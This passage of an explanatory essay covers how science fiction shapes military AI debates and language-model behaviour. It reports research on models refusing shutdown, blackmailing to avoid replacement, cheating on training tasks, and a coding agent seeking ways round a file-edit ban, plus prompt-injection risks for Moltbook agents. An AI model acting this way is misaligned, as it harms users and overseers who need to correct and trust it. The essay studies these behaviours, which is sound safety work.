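The most famous borrowed name is probably "Star Wars", the nickname for Reagan's missile defence plan. David Parnas, a computer scientist on one of the plan's advisory panels, resigned in 1985 because he thought nobody could trust its software. In MEL Magazine's oral history, Bankston says that the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle directly inspired the plan itself, and adds that some people trace it to domes in a series of novels about Mars. The link to the novels is hard to take seriously without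 documentary evidence.

These quotations show how officials explain themselves, but they don't establish that anyone bought or refused a weapon because of a film. Work's question could influence a budget debate, since few politicians want their country to be the one without autonomous weapons. Reynolds worries about this because such talk suggests that building weapons faster makes a country safer. But rivalry with China and Russia would have created the same pressure even if nobody had made *The Terminator*.

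### Whether the image hides simpler weapons

Reynolds mainly complains that talk of Terminators distracts from the duller ways in which AI is changing war. His examples include software that sorts intelligence, helps choose targets and passes data between commanders. Palantir said that its software was already informing targeting decisions in Ukraine. People who expect robots like those in the films may not notice such systems. Reynolds quotes the AI ethicist Giada Pistilli, who argues that focusing on science fiction feeds panic and neglects the actual risks.

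The argument is plausible for the public but less so for the officials he quotes. Work set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI, in 2017, and Shanahan ran it, so talking about science fiction didn't distract either man from data processing. Reynolds doesn't measure whether it distracted anyone else, and when Hoes and Gilardi tested for a similar distraction among newspaper readers, they found little sign of it.

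Kennedy's bill is better evidence for the complaint. Its off switch would apply to superintelligent models, so it wouldn't cover a simple program that misreads a radar signal or a swarm of cheap drones that attacks the wrong people. Other laws could cover those cases, but lawmakers who define the danger by a machine's intelligence have accepted the necessity claim in practice, whether or not they meant to.

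Campaigners against autonomous weapons chose the phrase "killer robots", and Reynolds cites research showing that science fiction supplied some of their story. The phrase is vivid, and it covers robots that aren't clever, such as a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face and explodes. But it also makes people picture a walking robot skeleton, so a defence ministry can truthfully reply that it isn't building one.

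David Kirby calls the helpful version of this process the "*WarGames* Effect", in which scientists who advise on a film use it to present a frightening future that people can still prevent. He told MEL Magazine that advisers on the 1998 asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the danger seriously, and that public hearings on asteroids followed.

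But these successes don't show that films about a generally intelligent, rebellious machine draw attention to simpler weapons. Asteroids have no minds, and the computer in *WarGames* can barely tell a game from a war. Each film gave officials a specific problem they could act on, such as an open telephone line or an untracked object in space. The nearest equivalent for autonomous weapons is *Slaughterbots*, which its makers could show to diplomats without first having to explain that the real danger doesn't look like the Terminator.

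## AI models trained on uprising stories

Companies train language models on enormous collections of text, which include novels, screenplays and plot summaries about AI uprisings, as well as years of online argument about whether machines will revolt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that stories of AI rebellion could shape what models expect of their own behaviour, and so lead them to rebel.

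### How a story could become an action

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. To predict the next line of a novel in which an engineer reaches for the off switch, it has to learn how computers in novels usually behave then. Its developer next trains it to answer as an assistant and tells it that it is an AI, and the model may connect that role with everything it has learned about AIs. If it is later in a situation like the one in the novel, the most likely continuation may be whatever the fictional computer did. If the model can send emails or run commands, it can take that action as well as write about it.

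Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a large language model to a performer in improvised theatre, because its role takes shape as the conversation goes on. The love triangle and the AI that attacks people to protect itself are both familiar plots, so the right prompts will lead the model to play the rejected lover or the hostile AI.

In simple cases, training a model on a description of an AI can make the model behave that way. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on text that said a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When researchers told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

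Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the harmful version of this process self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means that a system's goals or behavior differ from what people intended. He told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that models misbehave in much the way people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for the misbehavior they expect, or the predictions may have helped cause the misbehavior.

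Early evidence that stories about AI can influence a model's replies comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). The researchers examined a reply in which an assistant refused to consent to a shutdown and said that it enjoyed living and learning. They estimated which passages of training text would most affect that reply. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), the top passage was a scene from a sequel to *2001* in which HAL seems lonely and asks the crew why they have to leave. For a much smaller model, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing".

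The second-ranked passage describes a man dying of thirst in a desert and doesn't mention a computer. A model could therefore learn from stories about people to talk as if it wants to live, and deleting every uprising story would not remove those. Grosse and colleagues consider imitation a simpler explanation of the refusal than planning, but they call their evidence against planning weak. They searched only part of the training text, and their method estimates a passage's effect without retraining the model.

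### Changing what models read about AI

A better test is to change the training text and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with text that differed only in what it contained about AI. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from one model's text, along with unfriendly fictional machines such as HAL. For other models, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved either badly or well.

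The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would help an AI survive, gain resources or keep its own goals. One question came from the passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The last column gives the results after all the models had received the same training as assistants, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

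| Text about AI | Main questions | Held-back questions | Main questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad conduct added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Guessing between two options would produce 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is poor evidence that the added text made a model worse. The rise also disappeared on the held-back questions. The documents added at the end had a much larger effect, which spread to the held-back questions. This is good evidence that training a small model on text about misbehaving AIs can make it choose harmful actions, at least when the text comes late in training.

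The 21% in the last column is harder to explain, because the model trained on accounts of bad conduct throughout ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, a company that tried to protect its models by removing every uprising story from their training data could make bad behaviour harder to train away.

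The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed research papers and news along with the stories, and the added documents ranged from lecture transcripts to film plots. When the researchers tried fiction alone, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, it worked much less well than the documents about specific decisions. That may be because most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, or because the decision documents closely resembled the test. The models were also far less capable than current ones, and their multiple-choice answers may not match what they would do over a long task.

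### Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic has run related experiments on its own, much larger models. They concern the test, discussed in the dispute over *The AI Doc*, in which models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for this behaviour. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded it when training Claude to be helpful and harmless. It might have been a side effect of training for other tasks. Or the safety training might have had gaps, where Claude fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on.

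They now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of conversations, so it gave Claude little guidance on how to act when it had tools and no one was supervising. On this account, Claude treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. One clue is that the model behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

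Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. To counteract them, they generated stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Training on these stories reduced misconduct in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories describing an AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Misconduct fell further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

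These stories seem to have worked better than the ones in *Alignment Pretraining*, perhaps because they explained the character's reasons or because the models were more capable. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why the stories work, and say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough. Training Claude to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas also nearly eliminated the misconduct, and it took far less text.

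None of this proves that science fiction caused the blackmail, because nobody trained a version of Claude without it. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That short version leaves out the fixable gap in the company's own safety training, which the technical report treats as an essential part of the explanation.

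Nonfiction can have the same effect. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that an earlier model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because the model had been trained on the transcripts.

### Rewards and conflicting instructions

The main rival explanation is that models learn bad behavior later in training, from what gets rewarded. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that Claude's training data included plenty of stories about evil robots, yet Claude still mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be. It cites a coding agent on the platform Replit that kept looking for ways around a ban on editing a particular file. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks could produce this persistence without stories like *The Terminator*. As companies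 devote more of their computing power to such training, the group expects the text that models first learn from to matter less.

Critics said that publishing scenarios like *AI 2027* might help to bring them about. The group replied that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that companies could remove such text from their training data if it proved harmful. It also argued that if bad stories can make models worse, good ones should be able to make them better. Both sets of experiments later found roughly this.

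*Alignment Pretraining* weakens the claim that later training overrides the effects of the original text, because models first trained on different text still behaved differently after identical assistant training. But that assistant training didn't include the long training that rewards success on hard problems, which the AI Futures Project expects to dominate. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents about the constitution survived reward-based training, but the tasks in that training were chosen to make Claude harmless. Neither experiment shows what would happen if the rewards encouraged the opposite behavior.

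*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) proposes a different cause and tests it in 3,000 trials on four models. Developers reward models for pleasing users but also train them to be suspicious of users who might be trying to trick them. The paper compares this to HAL's contradictory orders, as Arthur C. Clarke explains them in *2010: Odyssey Two*. On this view, a model may act like HAL because its training creates a similar conflict, even if it was never trained on Clarke's work.

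Stories and rewards can also combine to cause misbehavior. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it must be a "bad person", and began to misbehave in other ways. The other misbehavior stopped when the researchers told Claude that cheating was allowed. Rewards probably explain the cheating, but the idea that someone who cheats is also likely to be destructive presumably came from human writing.

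### Moltbook

At the end of January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that looks like the discussion site Reddit. Once a person gives an agent access, it can post, comment and vote. The agents were soon discussing a religion called Crustafarianism and the end of the "age of humans". One post, a manifesto, called humans a plague. The investor Bryan Johnson found it "terrifying", and many people mentioned Skynet, according to the online magazine Futurism.

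Elon Musk saw in Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy first called it the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently, but later a "dumpster fire". The screenshots that first impressed him were fake, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*.

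The programmer Simon Willison told the *New York Times* that one bot on Moltbook posts about whether it is conscious, and others reply and "play out science fiction scenarios" from their training data. He called most of the result "complete slop". *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* (Muldowney, Hanna and Bender, 2026) was at least as dismissive. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told *Fortune* that the site probably mixed human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that people had chosen. A threatening manifesto there could be an imitation of a film or somebody's joke, so it is very weak evidence of a plot.

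Others saw a real danger, though the best argument for it has little to do with the manifesto. Stewart also said that agents acting on their own are "not science fiction". Platformer describes the security problems of OpenClaw, the software many of the agents used. OpenClaw has access to its owner's data and also reads messages and web pages that anyone could have written. Although Willison talked of slop, he warned that such agents "can be coaxed into malicious behavior". An agent with ordinary abilities and no grudge against humanity could leak its owner's files by following instructions in a stranger's post.

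An agent that was only playing a villain could do the same damage. Shanahan and colleagues argue that when role-play has real effects, through a user or through tools such as email, the difference between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so becomes "a little moot". If an agent publishes someone's private messages, the person is harmed even if the agent was only imitating HAL. But copying a motive doesn't give a model the ability to act on it. An agent imitating Skynet could do serious harm if it had a company's passwords, but not much if it could only post on a forum.

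Whether a model is copying a story still matters because it affects what the model will do next and how to stop it. A role taken from a story may disappear when the situation no longer resembles the story, and better training text might replace it. A goal learned from rewards could show up in situations unlike any film, and the company would have to change the rewards.

The blackmail test can't easily separate the two, because it resembles a thriller. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have results "visceral enough" to make the risk vivid to policymakers. A scenario designed to be dramatic may well bring out dramatic behaviour, so the blackmail rate is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

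Amodei replies to critics of such tests that real training may contain similar traps that developers recognize only afterwards. He adds that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training tasks. Real work can also resemble the plot, because companies regularly replace their models, and an agent that handles a company's email could come across the plan to replace it.
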